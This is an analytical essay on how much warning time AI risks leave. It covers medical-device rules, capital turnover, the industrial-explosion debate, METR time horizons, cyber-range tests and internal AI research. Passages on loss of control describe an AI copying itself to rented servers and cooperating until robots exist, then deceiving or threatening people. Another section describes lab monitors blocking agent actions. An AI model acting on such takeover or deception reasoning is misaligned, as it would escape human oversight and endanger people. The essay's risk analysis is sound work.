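Medical AI poses a different problem because developers may want to retrain a model every few months, and a full review each time would take longer than the retraining. In December 2022 Congress confirmed that the FDA could approve such changes in advance. A manufacturer can now include a predetermined change control plan in its device application. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan has to list the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one, and assess their benefits and risks.

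If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another application, as long as it follows its own test procedure and the results meet the limits it set. For example, a company might retrain a stroke-detection program to also work with images from another brand of scanner. It could not use the plan to turn the program into a tumour detector, because that would change the device's intended use. It also could not release a retrained model to hospitals if the model failed the agreed tests.

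These plans shorten the delay for later versions but still require the first review. How much warning time is lost depends mainly on how strict the tests are and whether the manufacturer monitors results after each release. The old Epic tool for predicting sepsis shows why monitoring matters, since its accuracy varied so much between hospitals that a test at one could have been badly misleading about another.

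A general chatbot usually falls outside this process, because its developer doesn't sell it as a medical device. The developer can replace the model overnight without asking the FDA, and a doctor who consults the chatbot about a dose may not notice.

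## How fast could AI-driven industry replace physical capital?

The delays calculated from registration and retirement records are based on the assumptions that owners will have about the same reasons to replace equipment as in the past and that factories can make about as much of it. Neither assumption always holds. American car plants stopped making cars within weeks in 1942, electric cars grew to almost half of new car sales in China within a few years, and Ukraine replaces its drones in weeks. Some researchers think advanced AI would cause a similar change across the whole economy.

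### Car plants in wartime

Between 1935 and 1941, American carmakers sold an average of 3.3 million cars a year, according to San Jose State University. They stopped making cars in February 1942. *The Auto Industry Goes to War* describes a stockpile of 520,000 vehicles that dealers could sell only to drivers the government considered essential. In 1943 the industry sold 139 cars. During the war, its plants made 2.6 million military trucks, more than 600,000 jeeps and 49,000 tanks.

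The auto industry switched to war production quickly. By October 1942, its war deliveries had reached an annual rate of $6.3 billion, over 50 percent more than in its best civilian year, according to *1942 automobile industry* (2013), a reprinted account of uncertain origin. Longer hours explain part of this, since the industry's war council told Time that plants were working three shifts a day.

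It is less clear how much of the old equipment was useful. In *Conversion for War*, Geschelin (1942) described plants converting with almost no new machine tools. But when Ford began making Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines, its existing tools covered only about a tenth of what it needed. The product probably explains the difference. An army truck is much like a civilian one, while a connecting rod for an Allison aircraft engine took 93 operations to make, compared with 25 for a Cadillac's.

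American industrial output tripled between 1939 and 1944, and the yearly value of aircraft production rose about 70-fold (Gropman 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*). Gropman argues that this was no miracle, because the country had plenty of raw materials, a large skilled workforce and two oceans that kept bombers away. The government took from August 1939 to May 1943 to set up the agencies that ran the effort. Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, found that productivity rose mostly in the aircraft plants with the least spare capacity, which improved their methods, bought more parts from suppliers and reduced absenteeism. A plant's normal output can therefore be a poor guide to what it could make under pressure.

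The war slowed the replacement of private cars, though, because hardly anyone could buy a new one and people kept driving their old ones. Factories can change what they make within a year, but this replaces old equipment only if the new products are meant to replace it.

### Electric cars in China and drones in Ukraine

Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, rose from about 6 percent of new car sales in China in 2020 to nearly half in 2024. Subsidies, cheaper batteries and restrictions on petrol cars in large cities all helped. The share grew by about ten percentage points a year, the same pace as in the earlier example of an AI system that takes ten years to reach every new car.

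But at the end of 2024, electric cars were still only about 9 percent of the cars on Chinese roads. Strong incentives had changed which cars people bought much faster than they had removed petrol cars from use.

Ukraine has no large stock of long-lived drones to slow the spread of new designs. It made about 800,000 drones in 2023 and about 2 million in 2024. Many carry explosives and fly only once, and reusable ones often last a few weeks or less. If drones lasted four weeks on average and every new one had a new guidance system, the constant-replacement formula implies that half the stock would have the system in under three weeks and 95 percent in twelve.

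Drones can also get new guidance from an added part. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year. The kits let a drone keep following its target after jamming cuts the pilot's signal. This technology is embodied in hardware, but capital turnover delays it very little, because the units are cheap and an army at war accepts failures that would keep a car off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their case for slow diffusion, so this example doesn't contradict them, but it does involve a use of AI that is meant to kill.

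### The case for an industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could speed up physical production enormously once robots and factories can build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, who use mostly existing tools. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
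2. Robots replace the workers. With current physical technology, a system of robots and factories could build a copy of itself about once a year.
3. Very small machines build things from the molecular scale up and copy themselves in days or weeks.

The third stage is much the most speculative, because it relies on analogies with living organisms and on past trends in manufacturing costs.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimates for an economy in which robots do the work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) starts from AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Binder then uses US government input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore used in aluminium smelting.

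Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers. Robots would remove that limit. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its output about once a year if it reinvested everything. A robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Many firms could therefore profit from scrapping equipment that still works but needs human operators.

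Other economists agree that growth would speed up. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically even if machines did no research. Economists disagree mostly about how soon and how smoothly growth would speed up.

### How long would the first doubling take?

Today's economy mainly produces consumer goods and services, and relatively few machines that make other machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, published on the online forum LessWrong, Binder estimates how long it would take to change this.

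A simple version has investors divert a fraction s of today's output into a new sector run entirely by robots. The sector reinvests all its own output and grows at a rate g. If it needs κ dollars of capital to produce one dollar of output a year, it matches the whole of today's economy after

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gκ/s) years

Suppose g is 0.6 and κ is 3. If investors divert 13 percent of output, roughly what Americans now invest in buildings and equipment, the new sector catches up after 4.5 years. If they divert only 0.1 percent, it takes 12.5 years. Binder's own figures are about five and twelve years. Even investors this cautious would delay the boom by only about eight years, because the new sector soon finances its own growth.

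The full model covers 71 sectors and calculates the fastest possible route from today's economy. It assumes that:

- robots and AI can do all human work from the start;
- every industry keeps its present production methods;
- consumption and net exports stay at today's level;
- all additional output goes into new capital.

Binder uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as the best single measure of the economy's size. Every industry needs energy, and producing more of it takes a lot of capital. Machinery and metals would double within months, but utilities would take years.

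| Scenario | Years to double energy output | Years to quadruple it | Years to reach eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free robot labour, equipment used as today | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots at estimated cost, equipment used as today | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots at estimated cost, equipment running day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Energy output does not double within two years in any of the scenarios, even though the model assumes maximum reinvestment. These figures assume that a new factory starts producing as soon as someone pays for it. When Binder allows half a year for construction and about a month for installing equipment, the doubling time in the fastest scenario rises from 2.4 years to about four. Realistic limits on saving raise it to between four and five years. With a one-year delay and only 30 percent of output invested, it is still under seven years.

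The four-year estimate depends heavily on construction time. Binder says six months is current best practice for a large industrial site, but most factories take one to two years. In the model, increasing construction time from zero to one year adds about three years to the first doubling. The estimate also starts at full automation, which could come years after AI can do all office work because the first robots still have to be built.

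Some of the other assumptions may be too cautious. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* argues that industries would abandon their current methods, which they chose because human labour is expensive and people have to be present. The economy might also have many more robots by the time full automation arrives, which would shorten the first doubling.

### What would happen to the old equipment?

Growth in Binder's model comes from adding new capital, and scrapping old capital hardly helps. Americans own about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment. Taking some of it apart for reuse would save a few months at most, because people still need most of it and much of the rest is housing.

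New equipment would soon outnumber the old anyway. If a capital stock doubles n times, at least

1 − 1/2ⁿ

of it is new, even if nobody retires a single old unit. That is half after one doubling and three quarters after two. With half of output invested and a half-year construction delay, Binder's model quadruples energy output in 6.6 years. If capacity grows in step, at least three quarters of it would be new by then. Under ordinary replacement, equipment that lasts exactly 40 years would take 30 years to reach the same point.

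Households would still replace their cars at about today's rate, because the model holds consumption constant. Roughly half of today's cars would still be in use after a decade, when there would already be hundreds of millions of robots. An industrial explosion could therefore remove the delay in replacing factories and power stations long before most of today's cars were off the road.

Rapid growth would also give firms a reason to build equipment that doesn't last. If output grows at a rate g, investors will value future income less by about the same rate, and the first T years of a machine's service account for a share of its lifetime value equal to

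1 − exp(−gT)

At an interest rate of 5 percent, the first five years of a machine that works equally well forever account for 22 percent of its value. At 70 percent, they account for 97 percent, so a firm would pay almost nothing extra for a machine that lasted longer than five years. Binder discusses this preference for cheap, disposable infrastructure in the Forethought podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*. At such high rates, today's service lives would be a poor guide to how long new machines stay in use.

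### Paying to build faster

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, represents the difficulty of rapid investment in another way. Instead of a fixed construction delay, it has an adjustment cost, which makes each unit of capital more expensive as firms try to add more of it in a year. For ordinary capital, the cost is

I = i + a i² / (2K)

Here K is the existing capital stock, i is the new capital that firms gain in a year, and I is what they have to spend to get it. The parameter a, which GATE sets at one year by default, determines how much extra firms pay to expand quickly. Firms waste about 5 percent of their spending if they add capital at a yearly rate of 10 percent of the stock, and a third if they add it at 100 percent.

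The parameter table in *GATE* seems to contain an error. It gives a loss of about 70 percent if firms spend at a rate equal to the whole stock, but the equation gives 27 percent. The 70 percent is probably the share firms keep.

Computing hardware has a much steeper cost curve, because chipmakers depend on specialised machines and materials that few companies can supply. With the default settings, adding computing power at a yearly rate of 10 percent of the stock costs about a third more than the ordinary price, and adding it at a rate of 100 percent costs ten times that price.

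In GATE, an investor with enough money can always build faster, but in Binder's model money can't shorten the construction delay. Real projects face both constraints, since a builder can pay for a night shift but concrete still needs time to set. The evidence behind GATE's default for ordinary capital includes British data from 1970 to 2000, a period with no attempt to double the country's capital in a year. GATE also treats ordinary capital as a single stock, so it can't show whether lorries or power stations would be replaced first.

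### The case for slower growth

The economists Jones and Tonetti expect tasks that AI can't yet do, which they call weak links, to hold back growth. If AI makes 19 of the 20 steps in building a power station almost free, the remaining step can still determine when the station opens.

How much this matters depends on whether plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. GATE represents this with a parameter ρ, which is more negative when tasks depend on each other more. Suppose AI can supply unlimited work for 95 percent of tasks, while the other 5 percent get no more workers than before. The economy's total labour input, which combines all the tasks, then rises by a factor of

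0.05^(1/ρ)

With GATE's default ρ of −0.65, the multiplier on labour input is about 100. With −5, the most pessimistic value GATE allows, it is only 1.8. The same advance in AI could therefore transform the economy or less than double its labour input, and economists can't yet measure ρ for an economy with AI this advanced.

Binder replies that workers whose jobs AI had automated could move to the remaining tasks. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This works if the workers can learn those tasks and if adding people speeds up the work, but extra engineers can't shorten a one-year durability test.

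Binder's estimate requires no new technology, so slow experiments are less of a problem for the first doubling than for the tiny machines that Davidson and Hadshar expect later. Building the first robot factories would still take a lot of trial and error. When Ford prepared to build the B-24 bomber, it found that there were no drawings for about a fifth of the plane and that many of the existing drawings were inconsistent. It expanded the original 7,500 drawings to more than 20,000. AI could do such work much faster, but the builders would still have to find out which parts didn't fit.

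Permits could cause a longer delay. American power projects that opened in 2023 had typically waited about five years since first asking to connect to the grid. Delays that long would make a first doubling in four years very unlikely, unless governments changed the rules or companies built their own power supply. Binder expects them to take steps like these, because the profits would be enormous and a state or country with strict rules would lose production to other places. This argument seems more convincing over 20 years than over four.

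Supply chains present a similar problem. The long wait for large transformers could hold up a finished power station until transformer manufacturers expand. Binder's model includes such dependencies between industries, but it has only 71 sectors, so it can easily miss a shortage of one specialised part.

Organisations may also be slow to use what AI can do, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability, so the gap gives some idea of how long the researchers thought deployment might take. But 69 years is hard to take literally, because the forecast for full automation was 48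 years earlier than in the previous survey, and changes in wording can move such answers by 10 to 15 years.

If robots spread slowly, the few years between the first robot accidents and widespread robot use could be most of the time people have to respond. Binder considers a delay of a few years negligible next to the uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That comparison may be fair when forecasting how large the economy will eventually become, but it is the wrong one for estimating warning time.

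The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. This is largely right, because the model finds the fastest route available to a planner who controls the whole economy, and real investors, voters and governments may not take it.

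Several observations could help settle the disagreement. If Binder is right, orders for machine tools and metals should rise steeply soon after AI can do most human work, well before electricity output does. Construction times should fall towards six months at ordinary sites as well as the best ones, and investment in equipment should become a much larger share of output. If machinery production is still growing by only a few percent a year after several years of highly capable AI, Jones and Tonetti or Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth. Comparing projects that wait for permits with similar ones that don't would show how much of the delay is due to regulation. Slow industrial growth now is not good evidence either way, because the fully automated economy Binder describes does not exist yet.

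### How many humanoid robots are there?

Companies shipped about 13,000 to 18,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, according to outside estimates, compared with more than 600,000 new industrial robots. Output has grown since. Candelon and Asséo (2026) visited robotics companies in Shenzhen and Beijing and reported in *The jagged frontier gets a body* that some were already shipping robots by the tens of thousands, but did not say how many of these were humanoids.

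In Binder's fastest scenario, there are more than 20 million robots about four years after full automation. As a check, Binder cites an Epoch AI estimate that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. Output in 2025 was about 15,000, so reaching even the lower figure would require a 330-fold increase in five years, with output doubling roughly every seven months. By comparison, American aircraft production grew about 70-fold by value in the five years to 1944, and the government paid for most of the factories. The humanoid industry is starting from a much smaller base, which makes rapid growth easier, but 5 million a year by 2030 would still be extraordinary.

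The robots also have to be useful. Candelon and Asséo think robots are already cleaning and inspecting at scale. They expect robots to handle parts on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and help generally at home in 10 to 15. Asséo helps sell robots in Europe for AGIBOT, a Chinese manufacturer, so these dates may be optimistic. Assembly-line work matters most for an industrial explosion, because robots that can do it could help build more robots.

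Humanoid output is an incomplete measure of progress towards an automated economy, since a factory designed for robots might not contain any humanoids. Binder expects many of the economy's machines to be robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes.

### How much delay do chips and data centres cause?

AI's own equipment turns over much faster than any other large capital stock considered so far. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, about 60 percent of all the AI computing power ever sold was sold in the last 12 months, compared with 5.5 percent of American cars in use.

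Chips also wear out sooner than most machinery, so old chips do little to delay the adoption of new ones. *GATE* assumes that about 30 percent of computing hardware is lost each year, based on a supercomputer whose processors lasted 2.8 years on average before failing.

Building new capacity takes longer. *GATE* cites a study of 635 chip plants, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. Data centres can be built much faster. In 2024 the AI company xAI took 122 days to build the first part of its Colossus data centre, in an existing factory building in Memphis. If AI companies suddenly wanted far more chips than manufacturers had planned for, they would probably have to wait about two years for new plants, even if they could build the data centres sooner.

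Computing power has recently grown faster than *GATE* would predict at a reasonable price. Its default settings make computing power ten times as expensive when companies add it at a yearly rate equal to the existing stock, and they have evidently been adding it at about that rate or faster. They may be paying a large premium for speed, or the default may overstate how much faster expansion raises the price.

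AI can sometimes gain new abilities without new chips, however. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Companies can use many of these improvements on chips they already own.

*GATE* makes the same distinction in its equation for effective compute, C, which is computing power adjusted for better software:

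dC/dt = C (dS/dt)/S − δC + IHS

S is software efficiency, and δ is the share of chips lost each year. I is the rate of spending on new chips, after adjustment costs, and H is the computing power each dollar buys. The first term multiplies all of C, so better software improves every chip in service at once. Better hardware appears only in the last term because it affects only new chips.

Suppose chip sales stopped, 30 percent of chips failed each year, and better software halved the computing power needed for a given task every 12 months. Effective compute would still grow by nearly 50 percent a year. The assumed halving time is within the range of 9 to 16 months that *GATE* reports from earlier research. This growth rate probably couldn't last long, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI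 research.

Once a model exists, a chip shortage would do much more to limit how many copies could run at once than to delay the first copy. The shortage would therefore give some protection against dangers that require millions of copies, such as a large robot workforce, but very little against those that require only a few.

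## Which AI risks need no new equipment?

Most dangers that require only a few copies of a model also require no machinery beyond ordinary computers. A criminal can send an AI-written scam to someone's ten-year-old laptop and empty their bank account the same day. The slow replacement of cars and factory machines gives no warning of such a risk, because the argument's first premise, that the dangerous use needs new equipment, is false here.

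The table lists the physical step each main risk depends on and the delay that step alone causes. The delays are rough judgements, and the one for biological weapons is the least certain.

| Risk | Physical step | Delay from that step | What else limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | None | None | Access to capable models, and the target's defences |
| Fraud and persuasion | None | None | Banks' checks, platforms' filters and people's suspicion |
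| Automated trading | None | None | Firms' risk limits and exchanges' trading pauses |
| AI research inside laboratories | Chips for experiments | None on existing chips, about two years if new chip plants are needed | Human judgement and the time experiments take |
| Loss of control of a deployed model | Chips to run on | Very little at first, years if the AI needs robots to replace human labour | Monitoring and limits on access |
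| Biological weapons | Materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill | Probably months to years for a novice | Screening of orders and control of materials |
| Autonomous weapons | Building or converting the weapon | Weeks to months for cheap drones, years for aircraft and ships | Military policy |
| Vehicle and device accidents | A new machine, or an update to a capable one | Years to decades for replacement, days to months for an update | Safety approval |

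Financial trading shows how little time a digital failure can leave for people to respond. In August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital switched on faulty trading software and lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The software was conventional, but exchanges would accept orders from an AI system just as quickly. Their main protection is a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far. This works because orders pass through a few exchanges, whereas fraudulent emails and phone calls have no comparable point where all of them could be paused.

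Fraud is also hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that people use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are is limited. Many victims each lose a little, and some never tell anyone. AI fraud could therefore become widespread before a society had good evidence of it, even if it grew slowly.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. A model that copied itself to other servers would need suitable chips, which data centres already rent out by the hour. Physical equipment probably matters more for how severe the harm could become. An AI system that killed most people would need robots to replace the workers who run power stations and repair chip plants. Binder estimates that an economy run by robots would take years to build even at the fastest possible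 pace.

This dependence on people might delay the worst outcomes but is a weak source of warning. An AI system that understood this would have reason to cooperate until the robots existed. It could also pay, deceive or threaten people into doing the work.

### Biological weapons

Biological misuse is a mixed case. A model can pass on information in seconds, but turning it into a weapon also requires materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, according to a 2026 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Still, Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

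These physical steps do not have to wait for capital turnover, because thousands of laboratories already have the equipment. An attacker needs access to a machine, whether it is new or 15 years old. The delay comes from controls on materials, supervision and the need for practical skill, which people usually learn from experienced colleagues. AI could shorten that learning without any change in equipment, though it is unclear by how much.

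Slow turnover could even make defence harder here. If manufacturers built automatic screening into new DNA synthesis machines, older machines would lack it until their owners updated or replaced them.

### How quickly are AI models improving?

If a risk has no physical step, the warning time depends much more on how fast AI improves than on how long machines last. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of that speed. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve for each model:

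p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p is the chance that the model completes it, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 80 percent of tasks that take a person just under seven hours. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

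A 27-hour horizon describes how long the tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times are for skilled newcomers to a project, who need longer than people who already know it. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR has found that models do worse on messier work.

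A model's results on some tasks at its horizon vary between attempts. GPT-5, an older model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest. Someone planning a harmful use who could try repeatedly and tell when an attempt had worked would care about the tasks the model sometimes completes as well as those it always completes.

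In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the time-horizon results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Some of the early growth in horizons was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. This matters less for current models because, for longer tasks, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need.

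*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human task times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon might really be 12 hours or 62. But at the current doubling rate, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress, which hardly matters compared with the 18-year life of a car.

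Data from inside AI companies show a larger discrepancy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, real work would trail the extrapolations by about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. A growing gap would make the delay longer, perhaps by years.

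The November update also included tasks that require judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Unfortunately, several dangerous tasks are easy to check. An attacker can tell whether they have got into a computer, and a fraudster can tell whether the money has arrived.

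### Breaking into a hardened network

Cybersecurity offers the clearest recent evidence of how quickly these risks can develop. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks that AI models try to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network. AISI reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

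AISI then spent five months designing and building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier ranges had a planted weak path for models to find, but this one did not. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

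The test conditions were easier than those a criminal would face. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A company with a good security team might notice an intruder well within 15 hours. The test is therefore a poor guide to what someone with an ordinary account could do today.

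It is better evidence of how quickly a capability can change. About seven months passed between the first success on a weak network and GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on a much stronger one. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the new range to hold for a lot longer. If a specialist government institute can be that far off, a hospital or a small utility is unlikely to do better at predicting when it will need stronger defences.

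### AI research inside laboratories

AI companies can use a model before the public knows what it can do. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release. OpenAI had already disclosed that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the model. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turning them into working attacks without human help.

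Deployment lag measured from public release can miss the first dangerous use, because an AI company's own staff may give a model access to code, computers and other models months before a customer does. They already have the chips, and they don't need to sell anything or persuade another organisation to adopt the model.

AI research is probably the most consequential of these internal uses, because it helps build the next model. Anthropic estimates that its own model led less than 1 percent of its research and development work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Leading here means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

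Anthropic based this estimate on about 15,000 tasks in its July work records and internal messages, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. More than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but Claude did none of it with full autonomy. Using Claude to rate Claude is an obvious weakness. Written records may also omit some human contributions, such as a conversation in which a researcher decides which experiment to run.

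A large share of the work doesn't necessarily mean much faster progress, since people could still be the bottleneck on the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the speed directly. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, according to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI with little or no human help.)

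This acceleration reduces the value of a long equipment life. If AI improves twice as fast, it advances as much during a ten-year delay in replacing machines as it would have in 20 years at the old pace. Evidence from the first machines then becomes outdated in half the time, even though the machines last just as long.

Outsiders can check little of this themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had requested the redactions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give several outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

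That access matters because the first sign of trouble may be in a company's logs. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's automatic monitor examined more than one billion agent decisions in August and blocked about 0.002 percent of them, or at least 20,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those go to people for review. Most of this behaviour may be harmless, but if one of the transcripts contained the first evidence of a serious danger, the public would have no warning until someone at Anthropic recognised and reported it.

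### Digital does not mean instant

Even after a capable model is running on a server, an organisation has much to do before it uses the model well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from the group's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general capabilities index, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

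Organisations can also take years to change software even when they don't have to replace any equipment, as many hospitals did with Epic's sepsis tool. When the danger comes from organisations handing important decisions to AI, this slowness can provide warning much as old equipment does, because some organisations switch years before others.

Criminals face some such delays too. A gang that breaks into a company still has to extort a payment and launder the money, and a fraud ring needs bank accounts that will accept its victims' transfers. These steps limit how quickly AI can multiply crime for profit. They give much less protection against someone who only wants to cause damage, because the attack succeeds once the target's systems stop working.

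Defenders can use the same models. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a government team that is testing frontier AI for cyber defence across the public sector. A defender can give a model the source code, network diagrams and passwords that an attacker would have to steal. But after a flaw is found, somebody still has to repair it, check that the repair breaks nothing else and install it wherever the flaw exists.

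### The exchange with Derek Thompson

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of the case for AI as a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan report in their Knight First Amendment Institute reply that he agrees AI has affected work slowly so far. Economic growth has been average, American unemployment is below 5 percent, and employment has risen even in jobs that seemed easy to automate.

Thompson is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. New AI models can have dangerous abilities that their developers did not expect, and Thompson thinks this makes AI unlike earlier general-purpose technologies. This difference could justify extraordinary regulation, including rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

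In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan separate two arguments that readers of their original essay often combined. They expect gradual effects on jobs because AI diffuses slowly. They think the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They concede that someone who misuses AI "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption" before doing damage.

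This concession is important for the argument about warning time because it means we can infer very little about misuse from slow adoption by hospitals, factories and offices, or from slow equipment replacement. *AI as Normal Technology* does not argue that there will be plenty of time to respond to AI cyberattacks, so it can't be cited to support that claim.

Kapoor and Narayanan still oppose extraordinary restrictions, by which they mean measures that act on predicted rather than demonstrated harm, place the burden on companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass ordinary lawmaking. They think the further a measure goes in these ways, the stronger its justification should be.

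They compare the physical equipment and materials needed for AI and for nuclear weapons. Governments could partly enforce nuclear non-proliferation because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the main techniques are widely known and capable rivals can match the leading models within months. Chips are a partial exception, which they discuss only briefly. Export controls can make it harder to train the next frontier model, but do little to restrict a finished model that anyone can download and run.

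### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They point out that the internet made new attacks possible, including worms that spread between computers and caused billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by making browsers and operating systems safer, distributing fixes faster and paying outsiders to report flaws, while governments did not restrict access to computers.

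Kapoor and Narayanan also cite fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until it fails. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test. For biological risks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening synthetic DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

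The record on computer security is encouraging, but fuzzers are an imperfect comparison. A fuzzer finds a fault, and a person still has to work out what to do with it. The models in AISI's test planned and carried out whole attacks, so they could replace more of the skill that most people have lacked to attempt one.

A more serious difficulty is that organisations also have to adopt the defences that would make them resilient. An attacker can use a new model immediately, while a school district may need a budget, a supplier and a time when systems can be taken offline before it can install better defences. The slow diffusion that Kapoor and Narayanan describe therefore works against defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise much of this. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, expect a difficult transition, and criticise the American government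 for doing little beyond making recommendations.

They answer that restrictions would be worse. A regime that relied on keeping models scarce could collapse after a single breakthrough made them cheaper to train, and a society that had neglected its defences would suffer more. This is a good argument for investing in resilience, but it gives no reason to expect that resilience in time. They also accept that limited measures, such as testing models before release, could give defenders more time to prepare.

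### Adaptation buffers

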